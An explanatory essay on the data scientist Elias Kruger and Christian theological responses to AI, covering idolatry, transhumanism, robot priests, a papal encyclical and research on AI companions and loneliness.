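# Elias Kruger on hope and fear about AI: redemption, eschatology and technology

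## Who Elias Kruger is, and the hopes and fears he answers

Elias Kruger is a data scientist with a theology degree who writes and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) as a Christian. He founded AI Theology, a blog that grew into a small network with a podcast and a Facebook group. In 2023 it merged into AI and Faith, a larger American organisation of technologists, ethicists and theologians. Kruger believes Christians should help direct AI towards human flourishing, the full good of human life, rather than expect salvation from it or recoil from it.

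That puts him between hope and fear about AI, both prominent in 2026. Some people who build or finance AI expect it to end disease and poverty. Others, including some who build it, think it may kill everyone. Kruger responds to both from within a Christian account of history in which human tools have a part, but not the main one.

### Career and organisations

Kruger did much of his writing on religion while working at a bank. In 2023, when he wrote the essay *Consulting an Oracle* for AI and Faith, he was a quantitative analytics manager and vice-president at Wells Fargo in Atlanta. He has a master's degree in theology from Fuller Seminary, an evangelical school in California, and an MBA from Regent University, a Christian university in Virginia.

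Kruger has left his job at Wells Fargo. Informa Connect's *Elias Kruger*, a speaker profile for a financial technology conference in May 2026, describes him as a former data science leader who has started a consulting practice for community banks, credit unions and fintech firms. By September 2026, Informa Connect listed him as managing partner of that practice, Long-Range AI Consulting, though AI and Faith's *Our Experts* still listed him at Wells Fargo in August.

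Kruger has spent well over fifteen years building statistical models for business, in areas such as marketing and personalisation, so he knows machine learning from applying it. He is neither a researcher at a frontier AI laboratory nor an academic theologian, and he writes short essays for general readers.

The blog was running by about 2018. In a post on machine learning that AI and Faith later republished, Kruger mentions watching a Netflix documentary the week before about the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The film reached Netflix in January 2018. His stated aim was to apply "a thoughtful Christian lens to the promise and peril" of AI. The podcast AI Theology followed in 2022 and ran for nine episodes, ending in 2023. In *AI Theology Podcast, Episode 3, Demystifying Christian Transhumanism*, Kruger interviewed Micah Redding, founder of the Christian Transhumanist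 Association, about the movement's origins and how it shapes Redding's own religious practice.

The leaders of AI Theology and AI and Faith, partners for years, began discussing a merger one June. In an undated notice, AI and Faith described AI Theology as "folding completely" into the larger organization, along with its articles, web portal and 1,000-member Facebook group. Kruger, already an advisor, joined the executive team. *Faithful AI*, AI and Faith's announcement of a story collection, places the merger in the autumn of 2023.

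It is unclear whether he is still on the executive team. The 2026 directory lists him as an "Advisor", but it gives the chair of the board the same label and lists the executive director as a "Contributing Fellow". The directory also shows that AI and Faith is much broader than the older AI Theology, which was a Christian project. AI and Faith's 223 experts include Muslims, Jews and Buddhists as well as Protestants and Catholics, so the organisation's statements do not represent Christian doctrine, let alone Kruger's own views.

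The distinction matters because Kruger has published little under his own name. There are two short essays, the machine-learning post and *Consulting an Oracle*, in which he argues that AI can become an idol. A third piece, a commentary on robot priests from AI and Faith, argues that AI continues God's creation. Its voice and reasoning fit Kruger's, but it is less certain that he wrote it. The three pieces total about three thousand words. The other sources are podcast conversations, the two conference profiles, which don't mention theology, and unsigned notices written as "we", including the one for the anthology of stories about 2045 that he helped to produce. Views that appear only in the unsigned notices are the organisation's.

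### Hope and dread in 2026

Techno-optimism is the view that technical progress will by itself solve most human problems. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out its beliefs in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on what could follow if powerful AI goes well. Amodei thinks such AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, defeat most diseases and speed up growth in poor countries.

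In August 2026, Alec Hill, president emeritus of the student ministry InterVarsity Christian Fellowship USA, published a Christian reading of both texts. Hill (2026), in *AI Peril #6*, argues that the two men credit their technology with godlike qualities and so implicitly give themselves the status of creators. Technology then takes over work that Christians have assigned to their faith, above all saving people. He also asks what an "aligned" AI, one whose aims match human aims, would be aligned to, given that those humans are sinful. He suspects that the powerful will use it to take more.

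Hill's questions are better than his quotations. He sets the tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" beside the manifesto, but it comes from an earlier essay by Andreessen. He quotes Amodei as predicting that "we will become a country of geniuses", where Amodei wrote of a country of geniuses in a datacenter, meaning machines. Hill also finds the word "grace" telling, but Amodei took his title from a poem by Richard Brautigan, and in the same essay he warns against viewing practical technological goals in religious terms. The charge of a substitute faith therefore fits Andreessen better than Amodei. These problems do not affect the question about alignment, which does not depend on what either man wrote.

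Some people hope for more than cures. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Probe Ministries, a Christian group critical of the movement, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of human nature as "a half-baked beginning", which people can learn to remould until they become "posthumans" with far greater capacities. Many transhumanists also expect a singularity, when technical change driven by machine intelligence becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2045. Hill uses the word more narrowly, for the point at which AI becomes smarter than people. Writing in 2023, Kruger thought that few people had this kind of blind faith in AI, "apart from a minority of secular transhumanists", and he worried more about subtler forms of misplaced trust.

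As for fears, Hill cites a group of experts who estimated a 12% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. He names no source, but the figure matches the median answer of AI specialists in a forecasting tournament held in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Practised generalist forecasters in the same tournament put the risk much lower, at about 2%.

In September 2026, researchers inside the AI laboratories themselves warned publicly of human extinction. In October, Ross (2026) interviewed Wes Woodell, a ministry technology strategist from Tennessee, for *Is AI going to kill us?* in the *Christian Chronicle*, a newspaper for Churches of Christ. The paper presumably chose that headline because its readers were already asking the question.

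Kruger's answer to the two moods is not unusual now. In November 2026 Steele Billings, president of Gloo AI, gave much the same answer in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, arguing that Christians must not stand by and are "called to shape" AI towards human flourishing. Billings has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Gloo sells technology to churches. Kruger has a weaker commercial interest in it, as he now earns his living advising banks on AI.

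### Where Christians place technology

Christians often tell the history of the world in four parts. In the first, creation, God makes a good world and gives human beings a task in it. The text usually cited is Genesis 1:28, where God tells them to fill the earth, subdue it and have dominion over its creatures. Many Christians read this as a calling to tend and develop the world. In the second part, the fall, people turn away from God, and sin damages them and what they make. In the third, redemption, God rescues people and the created world from sin and its effects and restores them. Christians believe God does this through the life, death and resurrection of Jesus. In the last, the new creation, God will renew the world, which many Christians understand as this world transformed rather than discarded. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the last things, from death and judgement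 to the final future of the world.

Technology usually comes up in the first part, under the human calling. Christians held tools in high regard long before computers. *Theology and Technology*, in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, recounts that St Benedict, in his rule for monks, told the official in charge of a monastery's stores to treat every utensil like a sacred altar vessel. In the ninth century the philosopher Erigena counted the mechanical arts as part of the image of God that humans received at creation.

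In *Thinking Biblically About Artificial Intelligence*, Gaudet and Ogden consider AI in light of the whole biblical story. Both work in the public sector, Gaudet in applying AI, and they write as Presbyterians for other believers. They argue that AI at its best is a by-product of the mandate in Genesis, as people take dominion over data and use it for their neighbours. Dominion here means stewardship on God's behalf, which rules out exploitation. They add that God has often worked through unbelievers, such as the king of Tyre, who sent materials and labour for Solomon's temple. This matters in practice to Christians who use AI, because largely secular companies built the systems they depend on.

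Gaudet and Ogden introduce the fall with the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11, whose builders want to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. They fault the builders' pride and see nothing wrong with the bricks and tar. They contrast Babel with Jacob's dream of a ladder between earth and heaven, in which God approaches Jacob, who has done nothing to earn it.

They write that "there is no neutral AI", but they also quote with approval the philosopher Justin Thacker's view that even a tool someone designed for evil is not itself evil. These claims are in tension, though they fit together if moral responsibility lies with the people who design and use the system. That is easy to accept for bricks but harder for a chatbot that a company has tuned to keep lonely people talking, because the company's aim shapes every conversation, whatever the user intends.

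Christians disagree most about whether anything people build can contribute to God's final work, or can only point towards it, as Gaudet and Ogden think. Patheos' *H+ 2*, an essay on transhumanism, describes redemption as "a gift of divine grace, not the achievement of human technology". It distinguishes two Latin words for the future, *futurum*, which grows out of what already exists, and *adventus*, which arrives from God. If the new creation is *adventus*, no amount of human progress can produce it. Christian transhumanists, who hold that some use of technology to transform human life is part of their faith, want to give human work a larger role. Strom, in *A Christian Transhumanist Confession*, affirms that Jesus will one day renew the cosmos, and also that science and technology can take part in God's mission of renewal. Michael Paulus, a university librarian who has written a book on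 AI and apocalyptic thought, takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*. He allows the hope that AI may participate in new creation, but only "when it is connected with the work of a greater agent". Neither Strom nor Paulus says that technology redeems anyone by itself.

This placing affects how a Christian judges AI. A tool that belongs to the human calling can help or harm a neighbour, and people can argue about its uses case by case. Once people expect it to redeem them, they give it a trust that Christians think they owe to God alone. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, the theologian Michael DeLashmutt argues that Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, who were writing before the present AI companies existed, raise information technology to "a point of ultimate significance". Christopher Watkin makes a similar charge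 against the companies themselves in an interview with The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. He says they are telling a gospel story of their own, good news for people "to believe and to invest in".

How much good a technology does doesn't determine which side of this line it falls on. A machine that cured every cancer would still belong to the human calling, provided nobody took the cure for redemption. A mediocre chatbot could be a false god to someone who trusted it with everything. So a Christian can accept or reject Amodei's forecasts about medicine without changing their theology. The forecasts are claims about biology and computing, and evidence from those fields has to settle them.

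The same holds for forecasts of disaster, where the story gives less comfort than it may seem to. Hill closes his essay by basing Christian hope on a God who is "both sovereign and good". But a promise about how the world finally ends doesn't rule out people wrecking much of it first. A Christian who is sure of the new creation still has to ask how likely an AI catastrophe is and what would prevent one.

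## Technology as a continuation of creation: the case before ChatGPT

AI and Faith's commentary on robot priests responds to an article by the journalist Sigal Samuel about machines that take part in religious ceremonies. Samuel's article was out by September 2019, when Mind Matters (2019), a news site on natural and artificial intelligence, discussed a remark from it. The commentary is undated but probably predates ChatGPT, since its examples of AI are robots and digital assistants. It also has no byline. The argument is AI and Faith's and possibly Kruger's, since the commentary may have begun on his blog, whose articles AI and Faith took over.

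### The argument of the commentary

Samuel had written that theology shapes AI and that AI will shape theology in turn. AI and Faith's commentary agrees, and argues that Christians should welcome AI's influence on theology. It rejects the picture of technology as an independent thing that confronts humanity. It describes AI as "nothing more than an extension of human intelligence" and concludes that a theologian in a world with AI is still doing theology with intelligence, with the same outcome whether neurons or silicon do the work.

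Those last two claims are hard to reconcile. A telescope extends sight because someone is looking through it. If silicon did what neurons do without anyone using it, it would be a second intelligence, and "extension" would describe only its origin. The word suited the AI of 2019 better than it suits a system that works alone for hours and chooses its own steps. It is also unclear who "us" includes. A warehouse worker whose employer times her with software may well see a contrast between the technology and herself, even though people built and run it.

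Kruger argues that God created the world through intelligence. He accepts evolution and holds that God acts in it by giving nature purpose and direction, so he is not defending intelligent design, the view that living things show marks of a designer that evolution cannot explain. In his account, people now use intelligence to create robots, as God used it to create humanity. He concludes that extending intelligence beyond the human body continues creation and that Christians should celebrate it.

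This argument would justify any invention. Chemists needed intelligence to make nerve gas, so by the same reasoning nerve gas continues creation as much as penicillin does. The comparison also ignores a difference that matters to most Christians, who believe that God made the world from nothing and called it good, whereas people work with what they find and often spoil it. The argument has some force against a Christian who thinks that building an intelligent machine is a sin in itself, but it doesn't show whether a particular machine is good.

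The writer argues that the purpose of technical knowledge is "the flourishing of all life on this earth". When people do not direct it towards that purpose, it falls short and is in that sense sinful, since the Greek word for sin in the New Testament literally means "missing the mark". The writer therefore considers it unacceptable to develop AI for its own sake or to maximise profits. Theology must inform its development, which is why the writer wants more "priest-technologists and pastor-scientists".

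The moral argument depends almost entirely on this standard, which rules out nerve gas and which a good part of the AI industry would fail. The standard is also vague. Within a few sentences, the commentary narrows "all life" to "human flourishing", and the two can conflict. For example, software that made factory farming cheaper might feed more people but make the lives of more animals worse. It is also unclear why the aim needs theology, since an atheist can want AI to serve all life. Theology could help explain what flourishing is, including whether prayer is part of it, but the commentary doesn't offer such an explanation. Its account of sin is thin too. Comparing sin to an archer's miss suggests that a person can correct it by aiming again, whereas many Christians think sin involves something wrong with the person.

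If the influence is a two-way street, and Christians judge AI by their theology while AI is changing that theology, their standard may drift towards whatever AI makes convenient. A church that had grown used to robot blessings might start to teach that a blessing never needed a person. The commentary's acceptance of evolution suggests a possible answer. Many theologians reread Genesis after Darwin without giving up the belief that God creates, so learning from science need not mean deferring to it on everything. But those theologians could say which belief stayed fixed, while the writer doesn't say which beliefs AI may properly change.

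### Extension or partner

The writer calls robot priests "a good start" and says they would augment human priests by enriching ceremonies or taking on duties when no human is available. The writer also endorses what Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told Samuel, "this is about partnership, not replacement". Delio thought the relationship between people and robots could be symbiotic if people approached it that way.

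Kruger begins by denying that technology is separate from humanity and ends by recommending a partnership with it. These claims conflict, because partnership and symbiosis both require two separate parties. "Partnership" could be meant loosely, as when a pilot speaks of working with an autopilot. But then the word promises much less than it seems to, because an autopilot has no obligations to the pilot and cannot take the blame for a crash. The choice between these views affects who is responsible for harm. If a priest sends a robot to a grieving widow and it tells her something cruel, the priest is answerable if the robot is an extension of humanity, but can blame the robot if it is a partner.

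Delio had gone further than partnership. *An Embodied vs a Silicon based Priesthood*, a Catholic rebuttal based on the Second Vatican Council's decree on priests, quotes her telling Samuel that AI challenges Catholicism "to move toward a post-human priesthood". Thinking of the sexual abuse crisis in a male and patriarchal church, she said she might want a robot priest, and that a gender-neutral one might overcome some of the church's divisions. The commentary leaves out these remarks, which describe something much closer to replacement.

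The usual Catholic objection is that a priest acts in the person of Christ. Sister Mary Christa Nutt, whom Mind Matters quotes from the Catholic News Agency, said this takes an intellect and a will that can cooperate with God's grace, which a robot lacks. The commentary recommends using a robot when no human is available, so a defender can't reply that the robot only extends a human priest who supplies both. The only people behind the robot would be its makers, who are absent and may not be believers. Many Protestants understand the role of a minister differently and would have less trouble with a machine that leads a prayer.

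Delio draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds were forming a thinking layer around the earth, which he called the noosphere. He believed the whole process converges on an Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. The Catholic hierarchy distrusted these ideas, and his main writings came out only after his death. *The Earth Groans, AI Grows*, from Delio's Center for Christogenesis, extends this account to AI, describing it as an extension of evolution and the next act of cosmic life. It argues that the outcome that matters is whether people build AI to exploit and control or to bring about greater unity, since complex systems collapse into chaos without love. Delio also discussed AI as a "biological extension" on the podcast AI Church Toolkit.

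The commentary and Delio's organisation make similar arguments. Both endorse intelligent machines in general as part of what God is doing, then make the moral judgement depend on a condition, which is flourishing in the commentary and love for Delio's organisation. Teilhard's followers have a fuller theory of why intelligence should spread into machines, but it is harder to believe because it assumes that evolution is heading towards a goal, and biology gives no evidence of that.

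### Christian transhumanism and its critics

Christian transhumanists also claim Teilhard as a forerunner. Kruger interviewed Micah Redding in 2022, and their conversation included where the movement was heading. The interview doesn't show that Kruger is a Christian transhumanist, because interviewers often invite people they disagree with and, going by its title, the episode was meant only to demystify the subject.

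Redding's Christian Transhumanist Association has a more orthodox membership than its name may suggest. *Humanity 2.0* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian body for Christianity and science, cites an unpublished survey suggesting that about three-quarters of members attend mainstream churches. The paper takes no side, and its contributors include the association's vice-president. The association regards Christians as co-creators with God and wants them to influence work on life extension, human enhancement, AI and ecology, though it does not endorse particular technologies.

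The paper's history shows how differently Christians have understood that work. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of science, wrote in 1620 that the fall had cost people both their innocence and their command over nature. He thought that in this life religion could partly restore the innocence, and the arts and sciences could partly restore the command over nature. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker, gave science a larger role. He wanted it to achieve universal salvation by bringing dead ancestors back to life, which Christians expect God to do at the resurrection.

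Today's Christian transhumanists are mostly closer to Bacon. Strom's confession of faith for the movement says that technology is not a source of salvation, because human selfishness corrupts even well-meant uses of it, and that technology itself needs redeeming. He is bolder about AI, arguing that if nature is God's technology, then human intelligence is artificial from God's point of view. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would bear God's image indirectly. AI and Faith's commentary also compares God making people to people making robots, but does not draw that conclusion.

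ISCAST summarises four objections to transhumanism raised by its executive director, Chris Mulherin. First, he argues that sin goes far deeper than any trait science could remove. Second, genetic changes cannot reverse the fall, and Christians await the redemption of all creation. Third, people are bodies, not stores of information, which is why Christians hope for the resurrection of the body. Fourth, while Christians wait for the new creation, they may prevent suffering and even prolong life, "but not at all costs".

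These rest on a larger argument, that technical immortality and Christian salvation are different kinds of thing. A person who never aged would have more of the present life, whereas Christians hope to be raised from death to a transformed life, as they believe Jesus was. Technical immortality would also come too late for everyone who had already died, including those who died young or in slavery, but Christians hope for the dead too. Fedorov saw this problem, which is why he wanted to raise the ancestors. Christians also understand salvation as a share in God's love, which people receive as a gift and which technology could not produce.

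The point about love is the hardest to answer because it would hold whatever engineers achieve, even thousand-year lifespans. It is a strong objection to the expectation that technology will provide what Christians mean by salvation. It doesn't show that a longer life would be bad, and Mulherin doesn't say that it would be.

In reply, the association largely agrees. In the ISCAST paper, it argues that eliminating sin by genetic engineering is "at best wishful thinking", and that hopes of uploading a mind to a computer have no philosophical foundation yet. It welcomes cautious critics so long as they do not delay progress that could reduce suffering. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about risk and speed, on which theology offers little guidance.

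One theological disagreement remains. Ron Cole-Turner, a theologian on the association's academic advisory council, argues that creation and redemption belong together, so nobody should separate God's redemptive work from the redemptive actions of God's creatures. He also holds that people cannot become like God without Christ. Ted Peters, a Lutheran on the same council, keeps creation and redemption further apart. Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, asks whether Christians might use transhumanist zeal and enhancement technology for "holy goals", but he expects the final future to come from God and finds secular transhumanists naive about sin. Cole-Turner's position is attractive to a Christian doctor who thinks healing is part of God's work. It would be easier to assess if he said what makes a cure redemptive as well as useful.

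AI and Faith's commentary is largely outside this dispute because its hope rests on creation. Its writer never mentions Jesus, the resurrection or the new creation, and does not promise longer life. The commentary treats technology as part of the human calling, as most Christians do, and so avoids the charge of offering a substitute salvation. But it has a weak answer to human malice, which a doctrine of redemption is meant to deal with. The writer admits that AI is "never free from malice", yet offers only better direction by better-trained people, who are the source of that malice. The commentary is also more critical of business than the association, which accepts some inequality as an incentive and expects new technology to reach the rich first and then spread.

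### Remaining human or becoming human

In 2026 Pope Leo XIV took up the question in an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in the industrial age. The Vatican released the encyclical ten days after Leo XIV signed it. In its best-known sentence, he tells Christians that their duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human".

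Delio answered in the National Catholic Reporter on 8 June. She praises Leo's defence of human dignity, his alarm about lost jobs and his refusal to treat AI as a neutral instrument. She also agrees that human limits, which transhumanists want to escape, make people capable of love. But she objects to his call to "remain" human, which she argues assumes that human nature is already complete and needs guarding, whereas for Teilhard humanity is still developing. Transhumanists use technology to escape the individual body, while Teilhard's alternative, which Delio calls ultrahumanism, treats technology as the medium in which people grow into a deeper shared consciousness.

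She also has an explanation for why people turn to chatbots for counsel and even love. The church taught them to look for God outside themselves, she says, and they have now found something outside themselves that answers. Her remedy is a deeper inner life, rather than the governance and protection Leo proposes. Her explanation is ingenious, but she gives no evidence for it, and loneliness would account for much of this behaviour among people who never had any church teaching.

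O’Conaill, in *Does ‘Humanness’ Evolve’?*, written for Ireland's Association of Catholic Priests, replies that Delio makes too much of the word "remain". He argues that Leo is defending a humanity that Christ transforms, so the word cannot mean standing still. He also argues that if being human is still evolving, the disciples could not have been as fully human as people born later, and even Jesus would have lacked whatever evolution has yet to add. Technology, rather than Jesus, would then determine what people are to become. Joe O'Leary, commenting below the article, answers that Jesus needed only to be a real human being to save the world, and that the Gospels are a seed that can go on growing.

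O'Conaill is right about the verb. His argument about Jesus is less secure, since Delio could say that humanity changes as a whole while each person in every age can love God fully. Her case is weaker in what it implies about AI. In a longer version of her essay, from the Center for Christogenesis, Delio denies that the Omega Point is a technological singularity, but adds that anyone who fears the coming threshold fears the place to which Christ is leading humanity. This threshold is the next stage of evolution, which she thinks people are now working out through technology. But a Christian may fear what particular companies are building because they have looked closely at it. Delio acknowledges that Teilhard knew the convergence of minds could end in totalitarianism, which seems a good reason to fear the threshold until we know what is on the other side.

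AI and Faith's commentary is closer to Delio's view than to Leo's. Its writer endorses Delio by name, finds purpose and direction in evolution, and welcomes intelligence outside the human body as a continuation of what God began. If Kruger wrote it, he was closer to Delio's view before ChatGPT. But the writer doesn't say that human nature is changing or that machines are drawing people towards Christ, and Leo would accept the demand that AI serve more than profit. Kruger certainly believes that Christians should help direct AI towards human flourishing. Delio and Leo would both agree with that, but they would still disagree about what a flourishing human being is.

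## Two kinds of idolatry: the argument after ChatGPT

Kruger's signed essay *Consulting an Oracle*, which AI and Faith published in 2023, is much warier of AI than the commentary on robot priests, which celebrated it as a continuation of creation. Kruger asks whether people will trust AI as they once trusted idols, and he ends by accusing religious people of their own idolatry.

### What ChatGPT changed

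OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Kruger thinks it changed what people were afraid of. They had worried about machines taking over repetitive work, and now they faced machines that did creative work, in some respects better than people. He writes that AI had gone from "an obedient slave to an intelligent partner", which repeats the earlier language of partnership, this time under his own name.

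He also thinks conversation made AI feel like a person. A search engine returns a list of links, but a chatbot gives an answer that reads as if someone had written it, so using it starts to resemble a relationship. A fluent answer can also make an absurd idea sound true.

Creative machines revived the question of whether AI might be aware of itself. Kruger thinks dwelling on this "misses the point". He is right that a chatbot can mislead or isolate someone whether or not it is aware of anything. But the question matters to his own argument, because if a companion chatbot had feelings, friendship with it would be less of a counterfeit, and the company renting it out might be wronging the chatbot as well as the customer.

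### What counts as an idol

The prophets of the Hebrew Bible condemned the worship of carved statues. Kruger argues that the concept of idolatry needs an update because the idols since the Enlightenment have been ideas such as progress, technology and government. He defines idolatry as attributing "ultimate value where it does not belong", and says it has more to do with what people trust than with what they bow to. He also defines it as undue affection for ordinary and temporary things, and treats the two definitions as equivalent.

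Trusting something too much is different from giving it ultimate value. A student who lets ChatGPT write all her essays trusts it too much, but she hardly gives it ultimate value. Most of what Kruger goes on to describe fits only the looser definition, excessive trust, which would count almost any bad habit as idolatry.

Kruger sees three dangers. Out of the vice of acedia, which he translates as laziness, people may let AI think for them and accept whatever an unreliable model produces. They may replace friends and lovers with commercial agents built to extract money and information from them. And as AI comes closer to AGI, some may found religions on it, worshipping AI idols and seeking their counsel.

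The weaker part of the first argument is that chatbots are unreliable, since they make fewer mistakes as the models improve. But better models may make people even less likely to judge for themselves, because people check a good adviser less often.

Kruger says that one AI religion already existed when he wrote. The religious chatbots that appeared soon after ChatGPT were more modest. In an interview with the University of Michigan (2023), the anthropologist Webb Keane described "godbots" that answer moral questions in the voice of Krishna or Jesus. One of them, AskDelphi, is named after an oracle, and Kruger's title also refers to one. According to North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel*, the app Text with Jesus charges $50 a year, and the makers of another, Ask Jesus, claim it gained 30,000 active monthly users in three days. People who pay for these apps presumably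 worship Jesus rather than the software, so the apps belong more with Kruger's commercial agents than with his new religions. A company decides what "Jesus" tells its customers, and it earns more if they keep talking. The anthology that Kruger later helped to produce includes a story about a "Jesus kiosk".

### How many people have faith in AI

As evidence that few people have blind faith in AI, Kruger cites a Pew report in which 85% of Americans were either concerned or ambivalent about AI's impact on society. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results of every survey in the series, and the closest match is December 2022. In that survey, 38% were more concerned than excited and 46% were equally concerned and excited, a total of 84%. Another 15% were more excited, so Kruger's 85% may be everyone else. Pew asked about AI "in daily life" rather than its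 impact on society, but Kruger's figure is close enough.

Americans have since become warier. By June 2026 the combined figure had reached 89%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. The change is greatest among adults under 30. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of them were more concerned than excited, up from 31% in 2021.

These figures don't show that idolatry is rare, though, because Kruger defines it by what people trust, and people can rely heavily on something they say they dislike. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, while remaining deeply sceptical of AI. Kruger seems to see this, since he turns immediately to the subtler temptations.

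Even if the believers are few, some of them are very influential. Levenstrong (2026), in *Made In Our Own Image*, recalls sitting in his own church while a former interim chief executive of OpenAI declared that humanity was giving birth to a new species. Inken Prohl (2026), a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, goes further in *AI and Religion*. She argues that people do not worship machines, but that AI has long since become a religion because the way people talk about it has the structure of one. She quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a "magical intelligence in the sky". Structure alone is weak evidence of a religion, since football also has rituals and devotees. But if the people who run the laboratories think this way, their faith affects products that everyone else uses, and Kruger gives it too little attention.

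### Companions and loneliness

Kruger's worry about relationships was largely a guess in 2023, but researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on it. The largest survey, run by Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third of the respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

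About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI as a companion have not given up human friends for it, which weakens the apparent support for Kruger. The link with loneliness is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell from their findings which explanation was right.

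A study that follows the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and about a year later reached 439 of them, a loss of 63%. People who stayed intensely involved with the chatbots had lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether the chatbots had reduced it or people had turned to chatbots because they already lacked company.

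The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with ordinary ChatGPT users, few of whom were looking for a companion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty such services on their computers. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked AI. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely and reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives.

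These effects are small. The participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better, and their general well-being did not change. The result supports Kruger's conclusion but undermines his explanation. He thinks people drift apart because they grow attached to a machine that talks like a person. But 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only about 3% of the collected conversations. The participants seem to have lost some human contact because they no longer needed to ask anyone for help, and it would be strange to call that idolatry. The gain in felt competence is a somewhat better fit for his worry about handing over one's thinking, although people can feel more competent without thinking any better.

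Other experiments have found no effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports mixed findings and concludes that the effects seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. So Kruger was right that AI can displace human company, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

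### The charge against believers

Kruger expects religious readers to congratulate themselves at this point for seeing through the false god. He then accuses them of a second idolatry, of "certainty and pre-established worldviews", and compares them to the Pharisees. His example is religious leaders who are eager to defend humans as unique and superior to any machine. He says these leaders feel a threat to their fixed ideas about God and humanity, and that the issue is "not one of accuracy". He calls it the idolatry of tradition when defending a belief becomes more important than facing new evidence.

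This leaves open the important question of whether the leaders are right. Showing that people hold a belief out of fear doesn't show that it is false. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether someone is clinging to an idea or has thought about it and still finds it true.

The best argument for human uniqueness does not depend on what machines can do. An essay from The Gospel Coalition grants that AI may already outperform any individual on several measures, but argues that "capability isn't the same as nature" and that AI lacks consciousness, moral agency and the image of God. Most Christians would say that a newborn bears that image as fully as a physicist does. If so, no test result could give a machine human dignity or take it away from a person. Someone who argues this way isn't ignoring the evidence about AI's abilities, because that evidence has no bearing on the claim.

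Kruger could reply that Christians who really believed this would not mind what machines can do. Yet many work hard to show that AI cannot truly reason or create, which suggests that they had based human worth on those abilities. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a conservative Protestant study centre, criticises such Christians for the same reason. It aims to uphold human dignity "without anxiety" while accepting highly capable AI as a good work of human hands. So a Christian can be certain that people are unique and still avoid Kruger's charge, which applies only to those whose certainty depends on machines being unable to reason or create.

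For that group the charge has some merit, since theologians have often explained the image of God as the power of reason. Dorobantu, a theologian who studies AI, argues that engaging with AI can inform how Christians understand that image. But The Gospel Coalition's claim that AI has no consciousness is at least partly a claim of fact. Kruger dismissed the question of AI consciousness as a distraction, and he can't fairly do that while asking believers to face new evidence about human uniqueness.

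Kruger asks which parts of the Christian story believers must let go of to make room for the new, but he names none. The commentary on robot priests had the same gap. An article in Christianity Today (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same biblical image, the golden calf. It likens AGI to the calf because only God, and not AGI, can give people the certainty they crave, whereas Kruger treats the craving itself as the problem. The two views are compatible if trusting God differs from being sure of one's own ideas about God. Kruger doesn't draw that distinction, and without it his charge of idolatry could apply to faith itself.

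### The middle position

Kruger's middle position follows from the two charges together. In his view, Christians should neither trust AI as a saviour nor retreat into what they already believe, but should steward the technology towards human flourishing with "humble hearts and open minds".

This rules out two bad motives, faith in a machine and fear for a doctrine, but it doesn't show that taking part is right. A Christian with neither motive might still refuse to use AI because of the electricity it consumes or the jobs it destroys. The middle position also leaves open what AI should be used for. In WORLD's *A reflexive fear of AI doesn't serve Christ*, the conservative evangelical Isaac Willour also places himself between fear and blind confidence, and appeals to the human calling in Genesis. His examples of good uses include translating the Bible, fighting child pornography, and his own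 campaign against corporate diversity and environmental policies. Plenty of Christians who share his attitude to AI would oppose that campaign.

### Dangers that need no worshippers

In September 2026 James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, expressed a fear close to Kruger's. He wrote in *Religion And Rogue AI* that his big concern was that people would treat their own handiwork as divine, not that AI would "become sentient and rebel". A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the real threat was the humans "holding the keys". That is a different worry, because people who control a powerful system can do harm with it even if no one thinks it is divine.

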